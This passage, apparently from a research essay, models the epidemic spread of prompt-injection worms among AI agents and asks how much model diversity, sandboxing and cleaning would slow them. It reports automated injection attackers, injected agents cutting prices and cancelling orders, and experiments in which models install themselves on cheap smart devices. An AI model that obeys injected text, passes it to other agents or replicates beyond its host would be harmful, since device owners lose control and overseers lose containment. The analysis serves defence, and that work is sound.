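For AI agents, the corresponding question is whether an attacker can find a working injection for each model and task. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a test of the company's automated attacker against GPT-5.1 on a replica of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, and human testers in 13%. OpenAI doesn't state how many attempts each side made, so GPT-Red may have written better attacks or tried more often, either of which would raise v.

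GPT-Red could also fit its attacks to a particular system. An AI agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the machine, then attacked the real one. It achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

*Climbing the Hill*, from September 2026, shows that a much smaller attacker can do something similar. The researchers trained an open model with four billion parameters to write injections. When they trained it directly against GPT-5.6-Terra, every attack failed and it learned nothing. After they trained it against progressively more resistant models, 18.3% of its injections worked on Terra, and at least one of ten worked in 45.0% of test cases.

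The attacker also worked against six models it had never trained against. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in 47.3% of test cases on GPT-6-Luna and 35.5% on Muse-Spark-1.2. Further training raised the Muse-Spark-1.2 rate to 82.3%. A low transfer rate for fixed texts offers little protection against an attacker that writes a new text each time. A range of models may even help such an attacker, because it can learn from its successes against the weaker ones.

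However, extra attempts help less than one would expect from the success rate of a single attempt. If every injection against Terra had the same independent 18.3% chance of success, at least one of ten injections would succeed in 87% of test cases, but the measured figure was 45.0%. For this attacker, v rises with the number of attempts but seems to level off well below 100%.

Neither experiment tested a worm. Both attackers ran outside the agents they attacked, whereas in a worm each infected agent would have to write text suited to the next one. In the AgentWorm trials, messages that agents rewrote at each hop became less effective.

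### Smart devices: what Anthropic demonstrated

An adaptive worm needs a language model, which normally runs on expensive chips. In October 2026, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, examined whether a worm could run its own model on cheap smart devices. Their experiments covered separate parts of the process:

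- A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, set up the software for running a language model on eight of nine types of hardware.
- Fifteen Android TV boxes, at about $55 each, jointly ran a model with 26 billion parameters. They produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second.
- A large model, GLM-5.2, spread a working installation to all eight emulated Android devices in four of five trials, and to seven in the other.

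The last result falls short of self-replication. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, ran on a separate server and installed the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B on the devices. The devices also accepted commands without a password. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the researchers therefore call the result an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

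They forecast that models with at most 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2's performance on these tests by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their historical rate. Tom's Hardware notes that they measured this rate with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A general index indicates only indirectly whether a small model can finish a long series of steps without a mistake. AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) quotes Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois, who found the work unsurprising but cautioned that nobody had independently verified it.

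The forecast matters mainly for cheap devices, because models of this size can already copy themselves on better hardware. In an earlier study, Palisade Research had agents break into a host through a flaw in a web application and install a model there. Qwen3.6-27B, running on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, but it installed a Qwen model rather than a copy of itself.

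### What each attempt costs

One reply to these results is that inventing an attack takes time, so an infected host makes fewer contacts before someone clears it. If each attempt takes a time t, an infection lasts a time D and a share a of attempts produces a new copy, then

R = a × D / t

Guan and colleagues found that their worm took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the language model. At first, the number of infected hosts grew roughly linearly rather than exponentially. If it rose steadily to half the network in five days and to 20 hosts in seven, the copies in one run worked for a combined total of about 85 days. They made 64 attempts, so t was about 1.3 days. With a at 32%, R is 1 when D is about four days.

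That is only a rough average for a small network. The first copies must have spread faster because many easy targets were left, so defenders would have had to clear the first infections sooner. In a larger network, later copies would also find more targets. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the worm may have been faster than a real one because it could use a shared pool of powerful chips from the start. But even Code Red, in 2001, tried six addresses a second.

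The process would be even slower on TV boxes. Anthropic used the measured speed and the length of the set-up task to estimate that installing a model on a new host would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for the 26-billion-parameter model. The table shows how many new copies one running copy could make if it made them one at a time and every attempt succeeded.

| Time per installation | Infection lasts one day | One week | 30 days |
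|---|---|---|---|
| 28 hours | 0.9 | 6.0 | 26 |
| 51 hours | 0.5 | 3.3 | 14 |
| 71 hours | 0.3 | 2.4 | 10 |
| 150 hours | 0.2 | 1.1 | 4.8 |

If owners removed the worm within a day, it would die out even in a complete monoculture, but few people check a TV box for infections. With infections lasting 30 days and an installation taking 150 hours, the worm can spread if more than about 21% of attempts succeed.

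If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, a worm would take 21 doublings, or about two months, to spread from one device to two million, roughly the peak size of the Kimwolf botnet (a network of hijacked devices). Tom's Hardware objects that infecting that many would take 6,300 years of work even at 28 hours per device. It correctly calculates the total work, but the worm's copies work at the same time. A better objection is that the infected devices would have little computing power between them. Anthropic's own estimate is the equivalent of about 40 H100s, a common data-centre chip.

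Making more attempts per host increases the damage a worm can eventually do, but not its chance of getting past the epidemic threshold. Suppose half of all hosts have a weakness that the worm can find, and each attempt on one of these succeeds 36% of the time. A worm that tries each host once infects 18% of the hosts it tries. If it makes up to three attempts per host, it infects 37%, but about a fifth fewer hosts per attempt, because it makes more attempts on hosts without the weakness. The effective v therefore doubles while R falls.

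Diversity also affects t, the time each attempt takes. In a monoculture, a worm can develop one attack and then reuse it within seconds. If hosts differ, it has to keep developing new attacks, so t stays long, but only while the worm keeps encountering unfamiliar weaknesses. With ten products and a million hosts, it could soon have an attack for each product and spread like an ordinary worm with ten exploits. Measuring how much diversity slows an adaptive worm would require running the same worm on uniform and mixed networks, and nobody has done this.

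### Detection and harder networks

Failed attempts can reveal a worm. If defenders notice each attempt with probability d and cut off the attacking host the first time they notice one, an infected host makes 1/d attempts on average, so R is a/d. For the Toronto worm, a is 32%, so defenders could hold R below 1 by noticing more than 32% of attempts, even if every host were vulnerable.

No published experiment has measured d for such a worm. Guan and colleagues ran no security software on their hosts. Their worm left regular traces, but they deliberately didn't build it to hide, and they warn that an attacker could use the same model to find ways to avoid detection.

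Size is another problem for a worm that carries its own model. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports experts' view that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would look suspicious. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports Anthropic's similar argument that an AI worm must choose between stealth and speed, which favours defenders. However, smaller models need only a few gigabytes, not every infected machine has to hold one, and most home networks are unmonitored.

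Real networks are probably harder to attack than these test beds, but how much harder is also unknown. In the Toronto experiments, every host could reach every other, so the worm had no segmentation to overcome. If only a tenth of hosts had a weakness and the worm couldn't tell which, *a* would fall from 32% to about 3%, and infections would have to last ten times as long for the worm to spread.

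This reply is weaker for smart devices. AFP quotes Chandrasekaran as saying that security on home devices "has historically been very weak". Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes, without needing an AI model to tailor its attacks.

### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses before a worm finds them, but partial patching is less effective against an adaptive worm, which needs only one remaining weakness. Suppose every host has the same five weaknesses, and defenders have a 90% chance of fixing each one, independently. A worm that always attacks the same weakness can infect 10% of hosts (v = 0.1). A worm that can find any of the five can infect 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With an R0 of 4, R is 0.4 for the first worm and 1.6 for the second. To bring the second below the threshold, defenders would need to raise their chance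 of fixing each weakness above about 94.4%.

Guan and colleagues propose adapting their worm's methods to find and patch flaws, but they didn't test this. OpenAI has measured results for prompt injection. It used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the Sol version then failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. One type of attack that had worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 worked less than 10% of the time on Sol. OpenAI reports that the model's ordinary abilities did not suffer.

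Those figures measure resistance to an attacker whose methods were included in the model's training. The attacker in *Climbing the Hill* succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of test cases on GPT-5.6-Luna and 45.0% on GPT-5.6-Terra, two other versions of GPT-5.6. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because the versions and tests differ, but a failure rate of 0.05% against one attacker can't be used as v for every attacker.

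## How much diversity among AI models would block contagion

The number of model families needed to stop a worm depends mostly on how well its text works outside the family it targets. A family here means a group of models so similar that an attack on one usually works on the others. Suppose agents divide equally among q families and contact one another at random. Let c be the number of contacts an infected agent makes before someone cleans it. Let a be the chance that a contact infects an agent of the targeted family, and t the chance that it infects an agent of any other family. One contact in q reaches the targeted family, so

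R = c × (a + (q − 1) × t) / q

R is below 1 if

q > c × (a − t) / (1 − c × t)

provided that c × t is below 1. As q grows, R falls towards c × t but never below it. If c × t is 1 or more, infections outside the targeted family are enough to sustain the worm, and no number of families will stop it. The formula for R also holds if infected agents rewrite the text to suit their own family, because every family is then in the same position.

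The table gives the smallest number of families that stops a worm with an a of 80%.

| Contacts per infection (c) | t = 0 | t = 2% | t = 5% | t = 10% | t = 20% | t = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | none | none |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 16 | none | none | none |
| 20 | 17 | 27 | none | none | none | none |

When each infected model has five contacts, keeping R (the average number of models it infects) below 1 takes eight families if t (the chance of infecting a contact from another family) is 10%, and 62 if t is 19%. When t is 40%, R is 4 with one family, 2.4 with five and still above 2 with a thousand.

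In the Arena data of Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time. If t were 44%, no number of families would stop a worm that makes more than 2.3 contacts per infection. None of those attacks had to copy itself, so t could be lower for a worm. But AgentWorm did copy itself, and still succeeded in 40% of trials on the most resistant of five models.

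### Thresholds from AgentWorm's success rates

In the AgentWorm projection, each infected agent contacts five others per cycle and owners then clean a fraction γ of the infected agents. With v for the average success rate, the number infected falls only if

5 × v < γ / (1 − γ)

The thresholds below follow from applying the model in the paper by Zhang and colleagues to mixed populations; they do not appear in the paper itself. They assume random mixing, equal numbers of contacts, and a success rate that depends only on the target's AI model.

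Suppose the worm works only on agents running Minimax-M2.5, with the measured success rate of 84%. If owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, the worm dies out only if those agents make up less than about 1.3% of the population. If owners clean half, the limit is 24%. The limits differ because an infected agent makes an average of 95 contacts before cleaning at the 5% rate, but only five at the 50% rate. If all model families were equally common and shared no weaknesses, stopping the worm would require 80 families at the 5% rate and five at the 50% rate.

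AgentWorm worked on all five models. In an equal mix of them, v is 63%, and owners would have to clean about 76% of infected agents every cycle.

If owners can't clean an agent until the cycle after it catches the worm, even cleaning every infected agent at that point would not stop the spread, because each would already have infected about 3.1 others.

### One resistant model or a mixture

Under random mixing, a worm's average success rate determines whether it can spread, so no mix of models can resist it better than the most resistant model alone. If every agent ran Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, each infected agent would cause 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 new infections per cycle, compared with 3.1 for the equal mix. Adding a more susceptible model for variety therefore helps this worm spread.

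Kimi-K2.5's advantage doesn't depend on one route or task. Zhang and colleagues tested nine combinations of route and task, and in every one, the worm's success rate against Kimi-K2.5 was below the average for the five models. GLM-5 resisted the worm better than Kimi-K2.5 in two combinations, but Kimi-K2.5 resisted it far better where the worm was most effective.

Wang and Saxena (2026) give a different argument for model diversity in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a study of AI agents that trade in financial markets. They write that a monoculture removes variation in susceptibility that would otherwise slow a worm. However, under random mixing and with the same average susceptibility, such variation reduces the final number of infections but does not slow their early growth.

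A monoculture is not necessarily safe even if its model is relatively resistant. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes three outbreaks for each of four models, in populations of 30 agents. The attack reached 90–100% of agents running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 77–97% of those running Kimi-K2.6, and 60–80% of those running GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of the four.

The main objection to using only the most resistant model is that nobody knows in advance which model will resist the next attack. AgentWorm succeeded more often on Minimax-M2.5 than on DeepSeek-V3.2 overall. But when the worm arrived through a web page and was meant to waste computing resources, it succeeded in 42% of trials on Minimax-M2.5 and 88% on DeepSeek-V3.2.

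A model's resistance to one kind of attack may also be a poor predictor of its resistance to another. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread between agents, found that susceptibility depended strongly on the model, but that general capability didn't predict it well. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of two models resistant enough for the researchers to test their apparent immunity further. But in LivePI benchmark results that Wang and Saxena cite, prompt injections succeeded 29.6% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 10.7% on Claude Opus 4.6.

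A hypothetical example distinguishes the average loss from the worst case. Suppose each new worm has a 20% chance of working on an ordinary model family and a 10% chance of working on an unusually resistant one. Each infected agent makes five contacts, and a worm that works on a family infects 80% of the agents it contacts in that family. Cleaned agents stay resistant, and every worm starts in enough places that it won't die out by chance.

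| Population | Average share infected | Chance that over half are infected | Chance that 98% are infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One resistant family | 9.8% | 10% | 10% |
| One ordinary family | 19.6% | 20% | 20% |
| Five ordinary families with independent weaknesses | 8.5% | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| Five ordinary families with the same weaknesses | 19.6% | 20% | 20% |

If weaknesses are independent, the mixture loses slightly less on average than the resistant monoculture and almost eliminates the risk of losing everything. The monoculture would lose less on average only if a worm had less than about an 8.7% chance of working on it. Even then, someone who most fears total failure might prefer the mixture.

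If all five families share the same weaknesses, the mixture has no advantage over one ordinary family. In the TRAP and Arena results, real models fall between these cases, with a large overlap in the attacks that work on them. A defender would therefore gain more from adding a model that fails on different attacks than from adding another brand. Wang and Saxena likewise propose measuring how often the same attack succeeds on both models in a pair.

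### Which models agents run

No census of deployed agents exists, but several samples give an idea of how concentrated they are. The effective number of models is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

N = 1 / Σ p_i²

The sum is the chance that two randomly chosen units, such as two requests, come from the same family. N is therefore the number of equally common families that would give the same chance.

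OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many developers, publishes data on the agents that use it. According to OpenRouter's *OpenClaw*, OpenClaw agents have used 498 models. OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* ranks models by tokens over 30 days. But in a 30-day period in late 2026, one model, StepFun's Step 5 Preview, processed 6.72 trillion of the agents' 14 trillion tokens, or 48%.

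Grouping the ten most used models by developer gives an N of about 3.6 if many developers share the remaining tokens. Counting only those ten models gives 2.6.

OpenRouter reports that, across all uses of its service, DeepSeek received 26.5% of text requests in the week beginning 19 October 2026. The three largest developers together received 65%, and N was about 6.

Academic designs for trading agents are a narrower and more concentrated sample. Wang and Saxena found in September 2026 that 12 of 15 ran on the GPT-4 family, which gives an N of about 1.5. These designs are research prototypes, so the figure doesn't describe the agents investors now use.

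The epidemic threshold depends on p, the share held by the model family an attacker targets. When families have unequal shares, R = c × (p × a + (1 − p) × t). The table applies this formula to the largest family in each sample, with c = 5 contacts per infection and a = 80%.

| Sample | Unit | Largest share | N | R if t = 0 | R if t = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw agents on OpenRouter | Tokens | 48% | 3.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
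| All text requests on OpenRouter | Requests | 26.5% | 6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Academic trading designs | Designs | 80% | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

In these examples, none of the three samples is diverse enough to stop a worm that targets the largest model family, even if the worm's text never works on another family. OpenRouter's overall traffic comes close to the 25% limit.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agent products and reports that nearly all rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If each product counts equally and uses one model family, N is at most slightly above three.

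These figures are a rough proxy for the share of agents running each model. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) states that its data exclude requests sent directly to a developer and that token counts don't measure the number of users. The data therefore omit OpenClaw owners who connect directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. A few very busy agents could also account for a large share of the tokens.

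Grouping by developer may also overstate diversity. Wang and Saxena cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These were ordinary mistakes, not successful attacks, but they give some reason to doubt that different developers' models fail independently.

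The shares also change within weeks. Step 5 Preview was so new that OpenRouter had recorded no usage of it in the previous 30-day period. Four of the five models in the AgentWorm tests had been among OpenClaw's ten most used in March 2026, but newer ones had replaced all four by late 2026. AgentWorm's success rates therefore don't show how susceptible the current population is. A cheap or popular release can come to dominate a mixed population before anyone has tested how well it resists worms.

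### What agents share besides the model

Agents that run different models can still get their add-ons from the same marketplace. AgentWorm's add-on version succeeded in 87% to 91% of trials on four of the five models, so mixing those four would give almost no protection against this route. With five contacts per infection, replacing a population of Minimax-M2.5 agents with an equal mix of the four would lower R only from 4.55 to 4.46.

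Frameworks are another shared layer, and separately developed ones can have much in common even when their code differs. Zhang and colleagues note that Hermes Agent loads instruction and memory files with the same names as OpenClaw's, can install add-ons from the same marketplace, and includes a tool for moving an OpenClaw agent to Hermes. Zha and Wang reported a worm that spread between frameworks without being adapted to each.

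Suppose all agents use Minimax-M2.5, half run OpenClaw and half run Hermes, and each infected agent contacts five others. The original add-on worm succeeded in 91% of trials on OpenClaw and never on Hermes, so R is 2.3, half the 4.6 it would be if every agent ran OpenClaw. If the worm also carries the version adapted to Hermes, which succeeded in 57% of trials, R rises to 3.7, only about a fifth lower than with OpenClaw alone.

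Owners also copy one another's instructions, and changing the model doesn't fix weaknesses in those instructions. Zhang and colleagues scanned 393 ready-made instruction files from two community collections. They found that 55% contained no security instructions, and none included an instruction to protect the agent's configuration from changes requested by other agents.

Finally, many agents can read the same false information even if none has infected another. Wang and Saxena gave three models a fake headline about an investigation into a company whose shares they held. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.5-Flash sold in all of them, so a mixture of these models would have offered little protection.

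The three models differed more when the researchers replayed, with one name changed, a false tweet that hackers had posted from the Associated Press account in 2013. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in 99% and 96% of decisions, while Luna nearly always held. In the simulated market, the tweet had no effect on a population of Luna agents, while 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents caused a crash in every run. Whether diversity helps can therefore depend on the false report, even with the same models.

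### Diversity compared with other defences

R is the number of contacts per infection multiplied by the average success rate, so halving either one halves R. The table uses the same epidemic model as the thresholds above. Its baseline is an equal mix of AgentWorm's five models with five contacts per cycle, and each row differs from that baseline only in the ways listed.

| Change | R if owners clean half per cycle | R if owners clean 5% per cycle |
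|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 60 |
| Add five equally common models that are immune to the worm | 1.6 | 30 |
| Move every agent to Kimi-K2.5 | 2.0 | 38 |
| Reduce contacts from five to two per cycle | 1.3 | 24 |
| Sandbox a random 70% of agents | 0.9 | 18 |
| Sandbox a random 99% of agents | 0.03 | 0.6 |

Sandboxing nearly every agent lowers R the most, but faster cleaning also has a large effect. Raising the share of agents cleaned per cycle from 5% to 50% divides R by 19. Adding immune models would have the same effect only if it reduced the share of agents running the five vulnerable models to about 5%. But cleaning depends on detection, and AgentWorm never disappeared from an infected agent by itself.

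Isolation works even if no one notices the worm. Each agent in OpenClaw's sandbox counts as immune to AgentWorm, whatever model it runs. Owners would still have to sandbox about 68% of agents to block contagion if they clean half the infected ones per cycle, and more than 98% if they clean 5%. Few owners seem to use the sandbox, so making it the default would probably do more than asking owners to switch it on.

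Limiting how many agents read each message reduces contacts directly. Wang and Saxena calculated that, at the 10.7% success rate of injections on Claude Opus 4.6, one infected agent has a 14% chance of starting a lasting outbreak if ten agents read its messages, and an 85% chance if 20 do. They treat 10.7% as an upper limit for a worm, because the next agent must also pass the text on. On a forum where 100 agents read every post, t would have to be below 1% for any number of model families to stop a worm, even if each infected agent posted only once.

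The *Share-Borne AI Virus* experiments also suggest that the speed of an outbreak depends more on how often agents are in contact than on which model they run. The number of infected agents grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps for three of the models and one every two to three for GPT-5.6 Luna. *Share-Borne AI Virus* attributes this to how often agents exchanged files and other work. Fewer exchanges would slow such a worm on any of the four models but would also make it harder for the agents to work together.

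Resistant agents might do more than avoid infection. In the experiments of *Mind Viruses*, a warning about self-spreading ideas was very effective at preventing spread, and warned agents often persuaded an infected agent to remove the idea from its own instructions. Suppose a share w of agents resists completely and each cures an infected agent with probability h when the two meet. Each contact then ends the infection with probability w × h, in addition to the 1/c chance of ordinary cleaning, and

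R = (1 − w) × a / (1/c + w × h)

With five contacts, an a of 80% and half of all agents resistant, R is 2 if the resistant agents only resist. If they also cure half the infected agents they meet, R falls to 0.9. A mixture containing such agents could limit a worm's spread more than its average success rate suggests. The warnings that Zhang and colleagues tested against AgentWorm were much less effective, so this benefit may not extend to worms that give agents specific technical instructions.

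Reducing contacts can also make diversity effective when it otherwise wouldn't be. If a worm's text works on 80% of contacts within its model family and 40% outside it, no number of families can stop it at five contacts per infection, but five families are enough at two contacts per infection.
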